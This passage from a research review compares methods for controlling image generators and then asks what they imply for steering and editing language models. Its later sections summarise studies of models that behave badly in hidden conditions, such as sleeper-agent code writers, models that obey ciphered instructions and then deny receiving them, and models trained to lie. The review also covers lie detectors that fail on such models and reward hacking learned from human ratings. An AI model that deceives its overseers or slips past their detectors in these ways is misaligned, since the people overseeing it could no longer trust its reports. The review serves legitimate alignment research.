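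All the methods in the table used the same generator, classifiers and measures, so the comparison is better controlled than most, but the methods were not tuned equally. Cywiński and Deja took the results for the other methods from the makers of UnlearnCanvas, and Cassano and colleagues reused those figures. Both teams chose settings for their own methods separately for each object, and Cassano and colleagues also tried 27 combinations of loss weights. Similar tuning might have increased SalUn's lead on objects or narrowed its deficit on styles.

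The SAEs had another advantage, because they had trained on activations from prompts for all 20 objects and all 50 styles. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half the styles, it removed those styles 99.8% of the time but the other half only 51.0% of the time. In a similar test, Cassano and colleagues' labels raised the removal rate for unseen styles only from 50.7% to 53.1%. Fine-tuning doesn't have this problem because each run trains on the concept it is meant to remove.

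Removing several concepts is hard for both types. Cywiński and Deja removed six styles one after another and report that SAeUron kept the remaining concepts much better than its rivals did. Cassano and colleagues removed nine objects, but compared only two SAE methods, SAEmnesia and SAeUron. SAEmnesia removed the targets 92.4% of the time, compared with 64% for SAeUron. However, SAEmnesia's average recognition rate for everything else was only 60.9%, down from about 90% when it removed a single object. Similar concepts also interfere with each other. In SAEmnesia, cats and dogs still shared their most active feature at ten denoising steps, as many as in SAeUron.

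A more practical test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A detector counted exposed body parts in the results.

| Method | Exposed body parts | CLIP match with ordinary captions | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 743 | 31.3 | 14.0 |
| CA | 838 | 31.4 | 16.3 |
| UCE | 182 | 30.9 | 14.1 |
| ESD, better version | 123 | 30.2 | 15.1 |
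| SAeUron | 18 | 30.9 | 14.4 |
| SAEmnesia, one feature | 47 | 31.0 | 14.7 |
| SAEmnesia, two features | 9 | 31.0 | 14.7 |

The SAE methods did best here, with little damage to ordinary pictures. But SAEmnesia needed two features to beat SAeUron, so the case for one feature per concept didn't hold up here. Two is still far fewer than the 205 features SAeUron used. Cassano and colleagues suggest that nudity was too rare in the training pictures for its information to gather in a single feature. The two versions of SAEmnesia have identical quality scores even though their edits differ greatly in strength, which is surprising if the researchers measured each version separately.

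Whichever strategy removes a concept, prompts designed to bring it back can sometimes succeed.

All these results come from early versions of Stable Diffusion. In a preliminary test on SDXL Turbo, SAEmnesia removed objects 64% of the time, but the classifier recognized only 45% of the other objects. Some of these errors may come from the classifier itself, which was trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The test included no fine-tuning method, and Cassano and colleagues leave diffusion transformers to future work.

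### Changing one attribute and keeping the rest

A user can make someone's hair blond by writing "blond" in the prompt, so feature steering is worth using for this only if it makes the change more reliably or alters less of the rest of the picture.

El Harzli and colleagues tested whether their supervised features could be recombined. They left certain combinations out of the training prompts, so that in some settings no character had both blond hair and blue eyes. They then took a prompt for a brown-haired, blue-eyed character in one of those settings and replaced the coefficients for brown hair with those for blond. The hair colour changed in every picture they inspected, which is good evidence that the features can form new combinations. However, an ordinary prompt can also ask for a blond character with blue eyes, so this result doesn't show that steering works better than prompting.

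Xu and colleagues' tests of D-Scope compare a new prompt with a single SAE feature more directly. Both methods started from the same noise in the same generator. The table shows the results for the best way of choosing a feature, divided by the results for the new prompt.

| Generator | Share of the prompt's gain in the target region | Share of the prompt's change outside it |
|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 88% | 42% |
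| Nitro | 60% | 18% |
| SANA | 76% | 57% |

The new prompt made the requested change more strongly, while the feature changed less of the rest of the picture. Weaker edits usually disturb less, so the ratio of requested change to change elsewhere matters more than either figure alone. That ratio was 2.1 times as high with the feature as with the new prompt on SANA-Sprint, 3.3 times as high on Nitro and 1.3 times as high on SANA.

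Both methods were scored on the same measures, but steering had advantages that the prompt lacked. It had a mask showing where to act, SigLIP 2 both guided its edits and scored the results, and it used the best strength for each picture. A fairer test would give the prompt the same mask, adjust both edits until they changed the target equally, and ask people to judge what else had changed. Wu and colleagues matched edit strength this way for StyleSpace, but all their methods steered a GAN.

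Prompting beat TIME's weight edits at showing the requested attribute and at leaving neighbouring concepts unchanged. But the comparison favours prompting, because Orgad and colleagues kept only requests that the unedited model could draw from a prompt. This excluded the requests for which a user would most want another method.

There is less evidence on guidance. Kulkarni and colleagues' concept controller easily beat classifier guidance, but they may not have tuned that baseline well. On its own, classifier-free guidance can't isolate an attribute, because raising the scale strengthens the whole prompt. To change only hair colour, it would have to compare two prompts that differ only in that attribute, as Concept Sliders does to build its training target.

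These results suggest that prompting is the better first choice when the generator responds correctly to the words and the user can accept other changes to the picture. Steering a well-chosen feature seems more useful when the rest of the picture has to stay the same. None of these studies tested prompting, guidance and feature steering all on the same attributes.

### Making pictures unlike the training data

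Artists sometimes want pictures that resemble nothing in a generator's training data. Writing an objective for this is hard because there are no examples of the desired result. The artist and researcher Terence Broad tried both strategies on GANs that generate faces.

In the first approach, Broad (2024), in *Expanding the Generative Space*, reversed the training objective. Broad froze the discriminator and trained the generator to make pictures that looked as fake as possible, by maximizing

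E<sub>z</sub>[1 − log *D*(*G*(*z*))]

where *D* is the discriminator's estimate that a picture is real. If *D* is 0.5, the expression equals 1.7. It rises to 5.6 when *D* is 0.01 and to 10.2 when *D* is 0.0001. It has no maximum, so training never reaches a point at which the pictures are fake enough.

Broad fine-tuned three StyleGAN models, at resolutions from 256 × 256 to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, with three batch sizes for each. Within 1,000 updates, the realistic faces became disturbing and then abstract. In *Still searching for an (un)stable equilibrium*, Broad (2026) describes how the outputs "collapse into a single representation". The common target formula predicts this when a score has no KL penalty to oppose it, because every picture converges on whatever the frozen discriminator rates as most fake.

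Taking the logarithm of the loss slowed the collapse. As training continued, the loss fell below zero, where the logarithm is undefined, so the optimizer had no reachable goal. The pictures turned into abstract shapes that were still changing after 100,000 updates. Broad later applied this endless process to untrained networks to make video art.

Results from the reversed objective were also hard to reproduce. A GAN's discriminator keeps learning to detect new flaws during training, so which images it classifies as fake depends on when it was saved. Reproducing Broad's results would require the same saved networks and the same sequence of random codes. Broad concluded that gradient descent was too hard to understand and control for this purpose, and looked for a way to work without it.

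Network bending inserts new calculations between the layers of a trained generator without changing its weights. It treats each unit's grid of activations as a small greyscale picture that a user can edit before it passes to the next layer. For example, if three neighbouring activations are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, multiplying them by 5 gives 1, 3.5 and 4.5, while applying a threshold of 0.5 gives 0, 1 and 1. Other operations rotate, shrink or shift the grid, or make its bright areas thicker or thinner.

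A single unit rarely has a meaningful effect, and a layer of StyleGAN2 can have 512 of them. Broad therefore sorted the units in each layer into three to five groups:

1. Generate 1,000 pictures and record every unit's grid.
2. Train a small network to identify the unit that produced each grid, while forcing the information through only ten numbers. Units with similar patterns end up with similar numbers.
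3. Average the ten numbers for each unit over the 1,000 pictures.
4. Use a standard clustering method, *k*-means, to group units whose averages are close.

This takes no labels, but a person still has to find out what each group does. In the face model, setting one group in the sixth layer to zero removed the eyes, and thickening the bright areas of another group in that layer enlarged the nose. Multiplying a group in the first layer by −1 removed the facial features, and shrinking a group in the fifteenth layer drained the colour. A user can also chain several of these changes.

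Setting units to zero in network bending is the same operation as in GAN Dissection, but the aim is different. Cui and colleagues considered the dark patches over dimmed lamps a fault, whereas network bending is meant to produce odd results by giving the later layers activations they never received in training.

Bending is more practical because a user can repeat a change exactly, adjust its strength, and still get a different picture from every latent code. Reversing the objective gives the user little control over the result, although the surprises can be useful to an artist.

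The comparison was not fair, however, because Broad applied the reversed objective to StyleGAN and bending to StyleGAN2, and the case for each rests on example pictures. The thesis lists better measures for this kind of work as a topic for future research. FID alone isn't enough, because it measures difference from the training pictures, and random noise is also very different from them. A useful test would measure variety separately from distance to the training data, then ask people which pictures they found interesting. It would also add a penalty for losing variety to the reversed objective, since the version Broad tested had nothing to prevent collapse.

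### What each kind of control costs

Which method needs the fewest resources depends partly on what the user can access. A closed service lets users only write prompts and choose among the generated images, unless its owner offers more. The table compares five kinds of control for text-to-image generators, using measured figures where the papers report them. The entries on skill are judgements, because none of the studies measured skill.

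| | Prompting and selection | Guidance | Fine-tuning | Closed-form weight edits | SAE feature steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The service's ordinary controls | Each denoising step | The weights | The weights | Activations during generation |
| Labels or examples | None | None without a classifier, otherwise a trained scorer | Prompts or pictures, and often a reward model trained on human choices | One pair of prompts per edit, plus any concepts to protect | 81,600 prompts for SAeUron, 1,500 for El Harzli and colleagues |
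| Computing before the first edit | None | None, or the training of a scorer | Under 2 hours for SliderSpace's 64 sliders | About 0.4 seconds for TIME | 28 and 59 hours for SAeUron's two SAEs, 12 minutes for El Harzli and colleagues |
| Extra computing per picture | None for a new prompt, *n* times as much for best-of-*n* | A second prediction or a scorer's gradient at each step | None | None | 2% to 10% for removal |
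| Skill | Little | Some | Much, including watching for reward hacking | Some | Much to build, less to use |
| Undoing it | Change the prompt | Turn it off | Restore the saved weights or remove the LoRA addition | Restore the saved weights | Disconnect the SAE |
| Combining edits | Easy to write, but words affect one another | Corrections can be added, but may conflict | Rewards compete, though sliders can work together | UCE coped with 100 erased artists but not 500 | SAEmnesia removed nine objects but damaged many others |

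Controlling a GAN by changing its internal parts takes less labeling, since finding the channel for lamps took only one marked picture. This advantage applies only to generators that produce a narrow range of scenes.

An SAE's long training makes sense when the SAE is used for many concepts. SAeUron's two SAEs took about 87 hours to train on one graphics card and covered 70 objects and styles, or roughly 75 minutes per concept. These figures exclude the time needed to record the activations and choose the settings. Cassano and colleagues count up to 210 trial settings for each new concept with SAeUron and 7 with SAEmnesia. However, each step of SAEmnesia's training takes more than five times as long, which offsets part of this saving.

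The SAE methods slow generation only slightly. Cywiński and Deja estimate that SAeUron slows it by 10%, but Cassano and colleagues measured 2.6% for SAeUron and 1.9% for SAEmnesia. On their hardware, SAEmnesia added 0.067 seconds to a picture that normally takes 3.55 seconds. Fine-tuning adds no time per picture but needs more memory and storage. The fine-tuning methods in the removal test used 7 to 31 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.8 for the SAEs. Most of them also produced a model of about 4 gigabytes for each removed concept, while the SAEs took up 0.2 gigabytes in total.

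Easy reversal can be a weakness. If a company publishes a generator with an SAE attached to block nudity, anyone who downloads it can disconnect the SAE and get the original model back exactly. The SAE offers more protection on a service where users can't access the files. A fine-tuned model can't be reversed this easily, as long as the company doesn't release the original weights or a removable LoRA addition.

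### When has each strategy won?

Outside control has the advantage when the generator needs to get better at something. Flow-GRPO greatly improved how well Stable Diffusion 3.5 handled the number and position of objects, and this kind of training can combine partial abilities into a more reliable one, while feature steering works with what the network already represents. Outside control is also safer when it isn't known in advance which concept will need to be removed, because an SAE may not have a suitable feature for it. When a prompt already works, the other methods add little.

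Changing a generator's internal parts has worked better than steering it with objectives when the network represents the target separately from everything else, as with artistic styles in UnlearnCanvas and many single attributes in StyleGAN2. It has also worked better when there are only a few examples to learn from. For example, rewriting a rule in a GAN caused far fewer side effects than fine-tuning did. It also suits a user who wants to adjust one picture by hand, because adjusting a feature or bending a layer changes the picture at once and leaves the model unchanged.

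The most useful missing experiment would repeat the removal test on a current diffusion transformer, with the same number of tuning runs for SalUn and SAEmnesia. It should include some concepts that the SAE never saw and have people judge the pictures. None of the studies above compares reward fine-tuning with feature steering on the same attribute, even though both can run on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Unlit bedrooms would be a good test case. One team could train the generator with a lamp detector and a score for picture quality, while another looked for features that control the lamps. At the start, the generator may produce too few unlit lamps for either team to learn from.

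## What does the image evidence suggest for controlling other AI systems?

Marks wrote up the unlit bedroom because of what it might mean for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *turning off lights with model editing*, he treats it as a template in which a model can do what its users want but doesn't, ordinary steering fails to change that, and a targeted change inside the model succeeds. A language model would fit the template if it could give the right answer to a question but instead repeated what users already believed, kept doing so when asked to stop, and gave honest answers once someone turned down whatever inside it produced the flattery.

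The first step matters because an internal change can only bring out what a network can already do. Marks thinks it very likely that DALL-E 2 could draw an unlit lamp. But Bau's group edited a different network, so the story doesn't show all three steps in one model.

### Why editing might beat fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the obvious alternative when prompts fail, and Marks offers three reasons why editing might sometimes do better.

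Editing may depend less than steering on people's ability to judge outputs. Marks imagines training a language model to write good economics papers. Suppose readers give a paper one extra point for better evidence and one for a more confident tone. A confident tone is easier to produce, so training on their ratings could mostly teach the model to sound confident, which is another case of reward hacking. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), studies have found that models trained on human ratings learn to give untrue answers that people prefer. If researchers could find separate mechanisms for writing truthfully and writing persuasively, they could strengthen only the first.

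Editing may also need less data than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might take many rated papers, while a few examples, or even none, might be enough to form a good hypothesis about the mechanism.

Finally, an edit may work better than fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs. Fine-tuning guarantees the new behaviour only on inputs like those in training, whereas an edit based on a correct hypothesis about a mechanism should work wherever the model uses that mechanism.

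Marks sees reasons for doubt in the lamp example. Light remained on the wall, so a clean result would need further edits. There was also no neuron for a single lamp, which suggests that some behaviours have no matching part to change. No one had shown that this approach had an advantage over fine-tuning either. He calls such work a "risky bet" that is attractive because it may fail in different ways from other methods. Another forum post, *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, argues that editing a model's stored facts is not an adequate alignment strategy by itself.

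### Bau's argument from resilience

Bau (2024) makes a separate case for internal control that doesn't depend on editing outperforming fine-tuning. *Resilience and Interpretability*, a talk given just after a faulty software update had shut down airports and businesses, describes a night in a Zurich hotel whose management system had failed. Staff could still get guests into their rooms because they knew what the system normally did, had a master key, and had permission to use it. They assigned rooms on paper and took payments through a separate card system. But the lights came on every hour and the heating went off, and nobody at the front desk understood what the system was doing, could override it, or was allowed to cut the power.

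Bau concludes that people can recover from an unforeseen failure only if they have understanding, control and permission. Ordinary testing measures a system's average performance, and red-teaming looks for attacks that someone can think of in advance, so neither prepares people for a complete surprise.

Whether people are able and allowed to change an AI system depends partly on money and ownership. Bau estimated that even small experiments on Llama 3 405B, a large language model with public weights, would need about $2 million of hardware. Bau's group was therefore building a shared service that would let researchers inspect and change the activations of such models. Bau Lab's *Creating Resilience in AI* describes the goal as a culture in which people have the "right, responsibility, and expectation" of controlling AI.

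This is a good argument for giving more people access to models, but people with access can also fine-tune them. Internal methods offer a distinct advantage only if they supply the understanding. Bau also claims that direct editing is faster than fine-tuning and, when done correctly, more specific and better at generalizing. The image experiments support the claim about speed but support the others less consistently, since UCE removed objects from newer generators while also damaging other objects.

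### Steering language models toward a topic

Language models allow a more direct comparison than image generators have so far. They write text one token at a time, and each layer computes a vector of activations for every token. Steering usually adds a chosen direction to these vectors, much as D-Scope does in a diffusion transformer.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared about a dozen methods on the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2, Google's open language model. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make the model include each one in its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces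 it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

They also tested most of the methods on detecting a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher value than one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
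| LoReFT | Fine-tuning that learns a change to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning with a small addition to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training finds one direction for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | The feature whose automatic label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
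| SAE feature chosen with examples | The feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | The direction that best separates texts with and without the concept | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose SAE features made them much better at detection but didn't improve steering. Image generators can also have features that are easy to read but poor for controlling the output.

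The AxBench results don't support the idea that editing needs less data. Each concept came with 144 examples, and LoRA and LoReFT used only the 72 that contained it. Another language model wrote the examples for less than one cent per concept. The strongest steering method, ReFT-r1, combines both strategies, because it found its direction by training on the same examples to make the desired text more probable. However, AxBench didn't test the methods with only three or four examples, the number with which rewriting a GAN worked well.

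The benchmark also favours prompting, because the Golden Gate Bridge is easy to ask for and the models had been trained to follow instructions. The lamp argument is about cases where prompting has already failed.

SAEs may have had a further disadvantage, because Wu and colleagues relied on automatic labels that often describe single words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". A feature that is active mainly in posts with that tag gets the label "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches for each site and chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

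On several sites, these features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better. The comparison with LoRA is loose because Jørgensen and Hansen took its score from the earlier benchmark without testing it on the new topics. Those topics may be easier, since prompting also did better on them than before. Choosing the best 50 matches also shows how well good features can steer, but not how often a user's request will have one. Even so, much of the original gap seems to have come from poor labels. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model, more useful for research than in products.

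*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) helps explain why prompting is hard to beat. It found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, a pattern that popular steering methods fail to reproduce. Heyman and Vandeputte trained small models to choose how strongly to steer at each token by imitating the effect of a prompt. These models outperformed earlier steering methods and compared well with prompting on AxBench. But the method needs a working prompt to imitate, so it offers little help with the lamp problem.

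Results also depend on how specific the request is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared steering with prompting on personality, sentiment and language features. Steering matched or even beat prompting on the broadest goals but fell far behind on more detailed ones, while prompting did about equally well at every level of detail.

### Does an edit hold up on unfamiliar inputs?

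The best evidence for the lamp argument comes from a later paper that Marks co-wrote, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). The researchers asked language models to decide which job applicants to interview, using pairs of applications that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the name. In simple tests, instructions not to discriminate worked. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% even though all the models had instructions against bias. The differences favoured Black over White applicants and female over male applicants.

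The internal edit starts with a separate collection of artificial texts. For gender, it compares the average activations for texts about men and texts about women, and turns the difference into a direction *u* of length 1. It then finds the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction and moves every activation vector *h* to it:

*h*′ = *h* + (*b* − *h*·*u*)*u*

If the averages for the two groups lie at 1 and 3, the midpoint is 2. Applicants at 1.2 and 2.7 both move to 2, so their position along this direction no longer distinguishes them.

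The edit kept the difference in interview rates below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%, even though its directions came from texts quite unlike the applications. It worked even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1% to 3.7% for versions of Gemma 3. Using the midpoint mattered because setting the direction to zero instead left some models unable to give a valid answer.

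Unlike the lamp example, this fits all three steps of Marks's template in a single model. It supports editing over prompting, but fine-tuning might have worked as well, since the comparison was only with prompts.

A test at Google DeepMind had the opposite result. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 on whether SAE features help detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the detectors had never seen. They expected a detector that used only a few SAE features to generalize best, because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns.

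Instead, an ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation vector, scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. Detectors with five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar examples but did less well on the unfamiliar ones. The team decided to give basic SAE research lower priority.

The experiment tested detection, and AxBench shows that detection results can reveal little about steering. The winning probe also reads activations, so the result counts against SAEs more than against looking inside a model. Marks objected that the experiment doesn't test interpretability fairly either, because no person used an understanding of the features to decide which ones to keep. But other studies also give reasons to doubt SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could match SAEs at several tasks where SAEs had first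 looked promising. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in a synthetic test where those features were known.

Results from image models may overstate how well SAEs work on other systems. Smith and colleagues list the removal of concepts from diffusion models among the few encouraging SAE results. A reader commenting on the post about the lamp wished that language models had internal controls as neatly separated as those of GANs.

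### When nobody can judge the output

Anyone can see whether a lamp in an image is lit, and GAN Dissection could use a segmentation network to mark the lamps automatically, but no network reliably marks the untrue sentences in an essay. Flaws in text can also be much harder for people to see. In an example from Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a model trained to behave badly in some circumstances writes a short function for storing users' messages in a database. The safe and unsafe versions look alike, and only someone who knows about a particular kind of attack would spot the difference. The hiring models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions, and the bias emerged only when Karvonen and Marks compared many matched applications.

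Editing would be most valuable in such cases, if it really needed less judgment of outputs. Image experiments can't test this well, because people can check the pictures. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing it in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They tried to make versions of Anthropic's Claude more honest in five situations, without using labels or examples from those situations. In one, Claude answered multiple-choice questions wrongly when the user hinted at a harmful purpose. In another, it obeyed instructions written in a cipher and denied receiving them, so a person who couldn't read the cipher couldn't tell that it was lying.

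The models were initially honest 27% of the time. Fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honest answers raised this to 52%, and adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it to 65%. Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations also helped, but less than the best prompting and fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on honest examples from other situations therefore made the models somewhat more honest in the situations that mattered, without anyone having to judge their answers there. This weakens Marks's main reason for preferring edits, though the comparison was uneven. The steering direction came from a single pair of texts, one in which a model confessed to harmful instructions and one in which it denied them, while fine-tuning used a whole dataset. Three of the five models had also learned to lie through special training, so they may not resemble models that become dishonest in other ways.

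Marks has since narrowed his case for internal methods. He expects them to help most when no available data can separate wanted from unwanted behaviour. For example, a model that reports what it believes and a model that reports what the user believes give the same answer whenever the two beliefs agree. If they agree in every training example, fine-tuning can't favour the honest model, but someone who could find the two mechanisms might switch off the unwanted one. Another commenter doubted that this problem would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting better data as into interpretability. Wang and colleagues' results give this doubt some support.

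Internal edits also need checking. AxBench used ratings of the finished answers to choose how strongly to apply each direction, just as Cui and colleagues looked at pictures to choose the lamp channel. If people can't tell a true economics paper from one that is merely persuasive, they can't use the papers to check whether an edit has strengthened the right mechanism. Even a successful edit doesn't prove that the hypothesis behind it was correct. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes edits that seemed to give strong evidence that a behaviour was located in one part of a model, when it clearly wasn't.

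Reading a model's activations might provide the missing check, but it works worst on models trained to lie, where a check is most needed. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, built 13 such models and verified that each one believed the opposite of what it said. In their tests, detectors that used activations or word probabilities were typically 81% to 85% accurate on ordinary models prompted to lie, but only 50% to 65% accurate on the trained liars, where guessing gives 50%. Training the detector hasn't solved the problem. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found that on unfamiliar kinds of lies, fine-tuned detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to spot lies.
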